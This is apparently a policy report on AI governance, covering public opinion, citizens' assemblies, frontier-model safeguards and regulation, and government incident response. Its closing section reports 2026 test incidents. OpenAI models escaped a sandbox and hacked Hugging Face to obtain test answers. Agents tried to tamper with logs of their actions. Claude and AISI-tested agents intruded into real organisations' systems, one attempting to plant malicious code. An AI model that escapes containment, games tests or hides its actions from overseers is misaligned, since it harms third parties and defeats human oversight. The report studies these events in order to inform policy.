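Hearings are also less useful when officials cannot say who wants to build. Developers often ask officials to sign secrecy agreements, partly to keep landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning of the plans. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found in 2025 that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centres had signed such agreements. A council could reasonably keep a company's name secret during early talks about land, but it has much less reason to hide how much water and power a site will use. Residents need those figures well before a hearing.

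In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed a secrecy agreement about a proposed data center known as Project Blue, and residents later learned from public records that Amazon was behind it. Hundreds of people attended public meetings, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site, which would have given it access to city water. The developer switched to air cooling and continued the project outside the city limits. The vote kept the project from using city water, but it did not give residents a veto over the building, its noise or its electricity demand.

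A community benefit contract lets residents or their council negotiate terms, such as payments, local hiring or a noise limit, that they can enforce in court. The outcome depends on what they could do if they refused a deal. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, in rural Michigan, rejected a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, and the township settled because it could not easily afford to fight the case. The settlement allowed the project and included about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local purposes. That was 0.2% of the $7 billion the developer then expected to spend. A state could help small communities by paying for their lawyers and engineers, ideally before a developer makes an offer.

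Binding local votes and temporary bans on construction give residents a stronger position. But people who live downwind of a gas turbine or pay the same electricity company may have no vote because they live in another district.

### What Americans think of AI

Far more people answer polls than attend hearings, and American polls on the pace of AI are consistent. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in a late September survey of 2,140 people, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

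When Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% chose it, but 63% still said "too quickly". Only 19% thought the pace was about right, so the extra option may have mostly attracted people who would otherwise have chosen the middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, though people can be surprised by progress and still be pleased with it.

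*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample surveys on AI in general. In each one, more people were negative than positive. Pew asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac offered a choice between more harm and more good, and 55% chose harm while 34% chose good. Positive views were much more common when there was no middle answer, but still a minority.

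Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

Public concern about AI has held steady since mid-2023, even as the technology has advanced. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, just after ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Most of the public's worry therefore predates the AI agents and mathematical proofs of 2026.

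Given these polls, politicians cannot claim that most Americans want AI to develop faster, but the polls do not show what people would give up for a slower pace. In the September survey, about 8 in 10 thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. People could support both because they did not have to choose between them. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. The institute campaigns for a pause. Support might fall if the question mentioned delays to medical advances or a Chinese lead, and it might rise if the question mentioned the chance of losing control of AI. A deliberative poll could test both possibilities.

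### Is the public able to judge, and in time?

The public can help decide how much risk is acceptable, or whether cheaper services justify a noisy turbine, because experts have no special authority on those questions. Some people object that AI is too technical for the public, and few residents could judge whether a laboratory has tested a model properly. An assembly should not try to do that. The French members dealt with aviation and home insulation with help from specialists, and the 40 people in Snohomish agreed on most of their proposals. The public seems to want experts involved too. When asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the Future of Life Institute's respondents put scientific organisations and regulators ahead of AI companies.

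The slowness of assemblies is a more serious problem. The French process took 22 months from the first meeting to the climate law. If the length of task that AI can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about six times in 22 months. An assembly should therefore avoid questions about particular models and set lasting principles, such as when officials may halt a system without waiting for a court. A permanent assembly would save the months that organisers spend on recruitment and basic training. In an emergency, officials will have to act first and explain their decisions to the public afterwards.

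Organised groups can also capture the process. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) found that speakers at planning meetings in Massachusetts were older than other residents, more likely to own their homes and much more likely to oppose new housing. Choosing participants by lot largely solves this problem, but whoever picks the question and the witnesses can still steer the answer. An AI company, or a university department that depends on AI funding, should not make those choices alone. Both opponents and supporters of the industry should help choose the witnesses.

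The last objection is that participation can make a decision look democratic after officials have made it. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, the head of a foundation that funds work on AI, writes that participation must mean "more than being consulted after the design is done". A government can reduce this risk by publishing, before anyone attends a meeting, what it has already decided, what remains open and when it will reply. If nothing important remains open, it would be more honest to publish the decision and skip the consultation.

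### How AI develops, or whether it should

Most of these exercises asked only how to use or manage AI. That was sensible in Snohomish, since a county cannot stop OpenAI from training a model. But a national government that asks only about safeguards can treat the answers as consent to continue, even from people who would have preferred to stop. Governments can also ask the public whether to allow something at all, as Britain did in its debate on genetically modified crops and Ireland did in its vote on abortion.

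There is no good democratic reason to bar a citizens' assembly from considering whether AI development should continue, slow down or stop. An assembly in the United States or China could take up that question, since those two governments have the most direct power over frontier developers, and could hear witnesses on the drawbacks of each option. Elsewhere, an assembly could decide what its government should support in international talks, or which AI systems to allow at home. Members would also need the right to answer "it depends" and to name the conditions.

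Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a global citizens' assembly to set the pace of AI development. They compare this development to a hunt in which everyone must cooperate to catch a stag, but any hunter who loses trust in the others can leave to catch a hare. AI companies and governments might similarly prefer a shared slowdown, yet race because each expects the others to race. Evaluators inside the companies could check that everyone keeps to an agreed pace, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators the companies hired, especially if the companies also set the risk limits. A globally representative assembly that is independent of companies and governments might be easier to trust.

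The idea addresses a weakness in company promises, but organisers would have to recruit members in countries where people cannot safely criticise their government. About one member in six would come from China. If the US government suspected that those members were following instructions, or the Chinese government suspected the same of the American members, the assembly could not provide the trust its supporters want. The idea would be worth trying first on a smaller question, such as which dangerous abilities companies should report to every government, where a failure would do little harm.

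## What safeguards should apply to the development of AI?

Development safeguards are rules on how companies train, test, secure and release advanced AI models. Governments need a way to check whether companies have tested their models properly, because few residents could judge this themselves. Lawmakers and companies have proposed safeguards for every stage of development, but most laws now in force mainly require companies to publish their plans and report what goes wrong.

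Suppose an American company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion decides to train a new model and sell it in the US and Europe.

### Which developers the rules cover

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so legislators use its training computation as a rough proxy for danger. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The main bill in the US Congress, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets the threshold at 10²⁶. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic figure for recent hardware, reaching 10²⁶ takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The company in the example would exceed both thresholds, while a university laboratory would fall far below them.

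Most proposals also set a financial threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends covering developers that pass 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most duties in the FRONTIER Act apply only to developers with both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. A laboratory that raised $2 billion from investors and sold nothing would be exempt from those duties, even if its model were as dangerous as any other developer's.

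The bill would let officials raise these thresholds but not lower them, which is probably a mistake. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Anthropic suggests moving to a threshold based on what models can do. The EU already has a partial solution, since the European Commission can designate smaller models one by one.

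### Risk assessment

EU law requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. The company also needs a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it will test for, which results would make it add protections or hold the model back, and who decides. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine American, European and industry frameworks, all of which call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the modest state bills that became law mostly copied existing company practice.

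The rules differ on which harms they cover. American bills typically cover disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Anthropic also proposes that companies assess automated AI research, because it could make the other dangers worse.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, and the company could easily claim that its model will save more by speeding up medical research. Both numbers would be guesses, and the people at risk would have had no say. Aviation regulators instead set a fixed ceiling.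 A failure that could destroy an airliner must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, however useful the flight is. AI testers cannot yet measure risk nearly that precisely, but a ceiling would at least stop companies from using optimistic forecasts of benefits to justify the danger.

Assessment of a new model should start before its release, because companies may use it internally for months, including to build the next one. Anthropic recommends a public risk report every six months that also covers any internal model substantially riskier than the released ones.

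### Security against theft

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without the company's safeguards, so a single theft could undo most of the other precautions.

Anthropic would require companies to guard against outsiders and their own staff, hire people to try to break in, and tell the government what kinds of weakness these attempts reveal. Companies could also report attempts at "distillation", in which a rival trains a copy of a company's model on that model's answers. Outside testers would need strong security too, since they sometimes receive models with the safeguards removed.

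CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that protecting a model's weights from another state's hackers could take years to achieve, because the weights have to stay in use while millions of strangers send requests to the model. It wants the National Security Agency to share its expertise with AI companies. Security is the least controversial safeguard, as companies don't want to lose a model that cost billions. But a company acting alone will spend only enough to protect its own business, which may be much less than the theft would cost everyone else.

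### Testing by the company and by outsiders

The company tests the finished model to see whether it can, for example, help make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and publishes a summary called a system card. The testers work for a company that wants to launch the model, so most reformers want outsiders to check the results.

Legislators have been reluctant to require outside evaluation. Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required it, but legislators removed the requirement from both. The final versions only require companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois went further in 2026 by making outside evaluation compulsory in SB 315, according to CSIS.

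If companies choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license the organisations that assess the largest developers. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random. Random assignment addresses the incentive more directly, provided there are enough good evaluators.

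There may not be enough qualified organisations to assess the risks of advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for specifying in detail how federal law should override state law while saying much less about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not exist. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that an earlier House draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, $300 million over about three years. That is small compared with what one large developer spends on a model, but it would help more than another disclosure rule.

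Evaluators also need proper access. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research made little of the most important evidence public. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would see unredacted reports, use the most capable models and publish any disagreement with the company. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators about the evidence they could not publish. CSET also proposes legal protection for independent researchers, so that a company could not suspend their accounts or sue them for testing its model.

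### Reporting incidents and protecting staff

AI companies should have to report safety incidents to the government quickly. They have reported several incidents that occurred during tests, but mostly by choice. New York's law requires reports within 72 hours, while California's allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's Code of Practice, a detailed guide to complying with the AI Act, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

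The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. In California, a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, by which time a warning is of little use. The FRONTIER Act would count the theft itself. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants compulsory reporting in the United States, with power to investigate serious incidents. Investigators could find out whether a company had left something important out of its report, which a reporting requirement alone cannot do.

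Staff may know about a problem long before anyone files a report. If an engineer learns that managers cut two weeks of safety tests to two days, reporting it may not be protected, because the cut may be legal and ordinary whistleblower protection mainly covers reports of illegal acts. California's law also protects reports of specific and substantial dangers to the public, but only from employees whose job involves assessing or managing those risks. Anthropic would extend protection to contractors and ban agreements that stop people from reporting. CSET suggests paying whistleblowers, as happens in other industries, since someone who reports an AI company may not find another job in the field.

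### Power to delay or withdraw a model

An outside evaluator might conclude that a new model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, while the company that developed it disagrees. Anthropic describes a way to settle such disputes in which a government agency could act if the company had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

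An agency with that power could abuse it, so Anthropic also suggests that officials might have to go to court, and would have to treat equally capable models alike. In an emergency, an order could take effect at once and lapse if a court did not uphold it. That seems a sensible compromise for a model that runs on the company's own computers, where the company can switch it off within minutes. If a company publishes the weights for anyone to download, no order can recall the copies, so officials would have to decide about these "open-weight" models before release.

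### What is binding in December 2026

The company in the example has to obey the EU's law and California's, and can in principle ignore the White House.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements | Consequences of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |
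| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Follow a detailed method for complying with the act | The company must show compliance another way |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
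| US executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government up to 30 days' early access | None in the order |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | None in law |
| China's rules on generative AI | Binding since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before a public launch | Officials can keep the service off the market |

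For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be 3% of that, or €600 million. A million-dollar fine in California would be less than half an hour's turnover. The EU can also inspect models and restrict their sale (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). These are the strongest published powers over AI companies in any democracy, but the Commission has had them for only four months.

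Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone settles what the auditors should check. These commitments are voluntary, as are CAISI's agreements to test models from five American developers before release.

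DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that a draft House bill could override all three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would also displace them. Replacing the state laws with licensed evaluators and compulsory assessments would protect most people better, because the rules would no longer depend on where they live. If Congress removed the laws and added little, the United States would have to rely on developers' promises.

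China comes closest to licensing models, but its assessment mainly tests whether a chatbot produces content the government forbids. The assessment covers only services offered to the public, so a company can use a powerful model internally without it. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. These would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

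### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covered. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials wanted 14. The signed version allowed up to 30 days and expressly ruled out a compulsory licence. The government went well beyond these terms soon afterwards.

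Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and a company that sells over the internet rarely knows its users' nationality.

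Anthropic said the US government was reacting to one narrow weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. The government, Britain's testing institute and other outsiders had examined the model before launch and found no general way past its protections, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

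On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day (Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

The American government had shown that it could take a model off the market within a day, but it had not published a standard that Anthropic could have met or that a competitor could use to avoid the same treatment. This precedent influenced how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited the model to a small group of partners and said it did not want this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a wider launch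 in July.

Critics on the left and right concluded that the voluntary scheme was not voluntary in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described it as preapproval in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that the administration was motivated by its long feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Outsiders cannot settle that, partly because the administration declined to publish the voluntary framework it completed in August.

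Just Security points out that a compulsory licence would need a basis in an existing statute or a new law. The government got a similar result through export controls. These are meant to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals, and they give officials no test of whether a model is safe for Americans to use. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with published reasons, court review and possibly a congressional override. If those safeguards had existed in June, Anthropic could at least have disputed the evidence.

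### Testing models like aircraft

Amodei's proposal to regulate frontier models like airliners would replace such improvised orders with a test that models must pass by law before release. Passengers cannot check an aircraft's safety themselves, and a manufacturer racing a competitor may be tempted to skip a test, so an official body sets the standard for every manufacturer. Amodei says Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and badly aimed rules might have missed them. By June 2026, he thought the evidence was clear enough for binding rules. Companies would also benefit, since they can plan for a known test more easily than for a sudden order.

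The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft engineers have studied crashes for a century, and AI testers have no comparable record of failures. Certifying a new airliner takes years, while AI companies release models every few months. Aviation oversight has also not always been independent. American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A law that relied on evaluators chosen by AI companies could repeat that mistake.

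Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, was open to this criticism. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and the companies they assessed could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

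Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects most strongly to the bill's procedure for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The court would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. The bill would also override state laws and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, so states could no longer fill the gap.

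Some of this was consistent with Anthropic's June framework, which listed court enforcement as an option. But Anthropic also said in June that Congress should not override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as the company's best proposals, and the draft fell well short of that. Hashim credits the draft with good rules on security and automated AI research. He also thinks the company wrote it to protect itself from a hostile administration. That is understandable after June, but a law designed around one administration's behaviour would remain in force after that administration left office.

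Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, and he promised to rewrite the part on state laws (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). In December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*). By then he had published stronger proposals, which received little enthusiasm outside Anthropic (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Until the company publishes a revised bill, legislators would do better to start from the FRONTIER Act and add the leaked draft's security rules.

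### The case against "extraordinary" intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should be much more reluctant to restrict models at all. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, written shortly before the June order, they describe three features that make an intervention "extraordinary". The first is that the intervention is precautionary, meaning it acts on expected harms rather than harms that have happened. The second is that it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The third is that it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

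By that test, the June withdrawal was extraordinary in all three ways. A testing law passed by Congress would still be precautionary, but it would go through the normal process of government. California's disclosure rules restrict hardly anyone.

The authors mainly argue that restriction achieves too little. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously expensive, but it could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and the authors estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To delay the spread of a dangerous ability, a government would have to license each release, restrict open-weight models and perhaps control where researchers can travel. A breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat these controls. The authors note that the United States once restricted exports of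 encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it, and that encryption later made online banking possible.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the targets of attacks. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and help schools, hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their systems. Software that finds security flaws faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have made it one of their main tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could take down major websites.

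One reply is that a few months can be very useful. Microsoft wants governments and industry to use the time between a breakthrough and its spread to strengthen the systems that attackers would target. A software company can fix a flaw and distribute the repair in weeks, but a hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment gains little from a four-month delay unless somebody pays for faster work. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders a head start. They also admit that the American government has been bad at the patient work resilience requires, which weakens the case for relying on resilience alone.

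Their argument also assumes that the harm comes from outsiders misusing a model. If a company's own system escapes its control, or thieves take weights that the company failed to protect, the company is directly responsible, even if a rival will soon have a similar model. Restricting the company is then no more extraordinary than inspecting a chemical plant. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for rules on security, internal use and incident reporting.

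The objection to precaution faces the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's harms are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warns that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if AI abilities advance suddenly.

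Kapoor and Narayanan are most persuasive on open-weight models. They ask whether supporters of restriction would ban these models, and supporters should answer. Neither Congress nor the European Commission can stop a Chinese developer from putting one online. Testing models before release would still be worthwhile, because officials who know that a new ability will be widely available in six months can tell hospitals and power companies what to fix first.

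## What must government be able to do when something goes wrong?

Most of the agenda depends on government's ability to carry it out. A testing law needs officials who can test a model, and income support needs an office that can pay it. A warning that a dangerous AI capability will soon spread helps a hospital only if someone in government sends it and the hospital has the staff and money to act on it.

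*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government get better at noticing new AI risks, changing policy quickly and responding to incidents. To respond to an incident, officials have to detect it, decide who is in charge, contain the damage, inform the public, restore services and learn from what happened.

### An attack through hospital software

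Suppose a criminal group uses AI agents to break into a company whose software delivers blood-test results to 60 hospitals in England. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the attackers send out a corrupted update, and results begin to disappear.

Similar attacks have already happened, apparently without AI. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's hospitals. On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals in south-east London, and the two worst-affected trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. A minister opened the Commons debate on a new cyber security bill by describing the events of that morning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

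| Phase | Who acts | Staff and information needed | Legal power in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Supplier, hospital IT teams, National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | People on duty at night; reports from all 60 hospitals in one place | Hospitals must report; most software suppliers need not |
| Take charge | Health department, with the NCSC advising | A duty officer with real authority; a rehearsed plan | Enough, if ministers name a leader |
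| Contain | Hospitals, supplier, AI developer | Engineers and doctors; a list of everyone who uses the software | Ministers would need emergency regulations to give orders to the supplier or developer |
| Inform | Health department and NHS England | Press officers; a current list of open hospitals | Enough |
| Restore | Hospitals and supplier | Technicians; clean backups; spare laboratories | Enough, but skilled staff are scarce |
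| Learn | No permanent body | Independent investigators; the companies' records | Regulators can investigate only possible breaches of their own rules |

Each hospital might mistake the missing results for an ordinary fault, so the supplier is more likely to recognise an attack. Hospitals currently have 72 hours to report a serious incident. The UK government's *Incident reporting* explains that the bill would require them to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and send a fuller report after 72 hours. Shelby (2026), a computer scientist at Oxford, writes that the bill would also extend the rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and suppliers that officials designate as critical. The supplier in the example would probably have to comply, but not soon, since Compliance Hub expected the bill to become law in late 2026 and to have little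 effect until around 2028.

Even 24 hours is a long time in an AI attack. When OpenAI's models broke into another company during a test in July 2026, they did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The supplier's engineers therefore need someone they can call immediately. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that the US government have at least one hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. Britain could set up a similar hotline for the cost of a few salaries.

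Somebody then has to take charge. After WannaCry, the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, found that the health department had a plan but had never tested it locally, so it was not clear at first who should lead. Some staff who had lost their email organised the response on WhatsApp. The NCSC, which leads Britain's cyber defence, is busy. POST, Parliament's science research office, notes that 204 of the 429 incidents in the centre's 2025 review were "nationally significant", or about four a week. The government is also merging NHS England, which runs the health service, into the health department, and a reorganisation makes it easier for each team to assume that another is dealing with a problem. Wasil and colleagues recommend assigning each agency's duties beforehand, agreeing what sets off an emergency plan, and holding regular drills.

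The person in charge must decide whether to contain the attack by disconnecting the software everywhere. Disconnecting it protects hospitals the attackers have not yet reached but leaves doctors without results for patients already in surgery, so a senior doctor should share the decision. The law firm Gowling WLG says the bill would let ministers order steps such as temporarily isolating a network.

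The AI developer may also be able to find the attackers' account, close it and tell officials which other companies the agents have tried to enter. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to have emergency powers to get information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model. Without such powers, officials can only ask companies to help. A company such as OpenAI would probably agree, since it would not want to be blamed for deaths in hospitals. But if the criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company can provide this help.

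Patients need to know which hospitals can treat them. The UK government can tell them by sending an alert to every phone in an area, using a system included in its Resilience Action Plan. It can also ask the public for help, as the health service did a week after the Synnovis attack, when it appealed for donors with type O blood. Hospitals could not match blood as quickly as usual, and type O is safe for most patients. Rumours are harder to deal with, especially if the attackers also use AI to forge announcements. A report described by Think Digital Partners (2026) urges Britain to adopt an AI crisis response strategy, and asks AI companies to show prominent warnings when people question a chatbot about an unfolding event. Such warnings would help people who ask whether their local emergency department is open.

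Restoring the service means sending urgent samples to other laboratories, writing results on paper and rebuilding the system from backups the attackers have not touched. Synnovis took months to recover fully. Britain may struggle to find enough people for this work. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that a third of the government's cyber security posts were vacant or filled by temporary staff.

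Britain is weakest at learning from attacks. Its Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates plane crashes and publishes what it finds, but it has no equivalent for cyber or AI incidents. After a 2022 attack on Advanced, another supplier of health software, the data-protection regulator took more than two and a half years to fine the company £3.07 million, and its investigation mainly settled whether Advanced had broken the law. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board until the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American phone companies. CNAS wants a permanent way to review AI incidents.

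### When companies' own models broke in

Several AI models entered real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and the incidents show how well detection and reporting work in practice. The best known involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) describes how OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. Around 9 July the models began to break out, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

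Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and told the police. Covino and colleagues report that OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's public description of the attack, and that the two companies first spoke on 20 July. On either account, the victim knew before the company running the models. Logs alone may not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues report that the roughly 1,200 agents involved also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

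OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents on 23 and 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Meta's models have also tried to hack real systems, according to a Washington Post article summarised in CSET's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

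On 28 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI, detected unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs had taken action against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into public software. A volunteer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and later told GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and others affected. It found no resulting harm. But the activity had started on 25 July, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. A hospital's IT department, which has less specialist expertise, could also miss such activity for days.

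The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the White House or the federal cyber agencies before its announcement. President Trump's technology adviser later received a briefing, and two members of Congress proposed an AI "kill switch" bill, according to the office of Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy groups asked the administration for an independent investigation.

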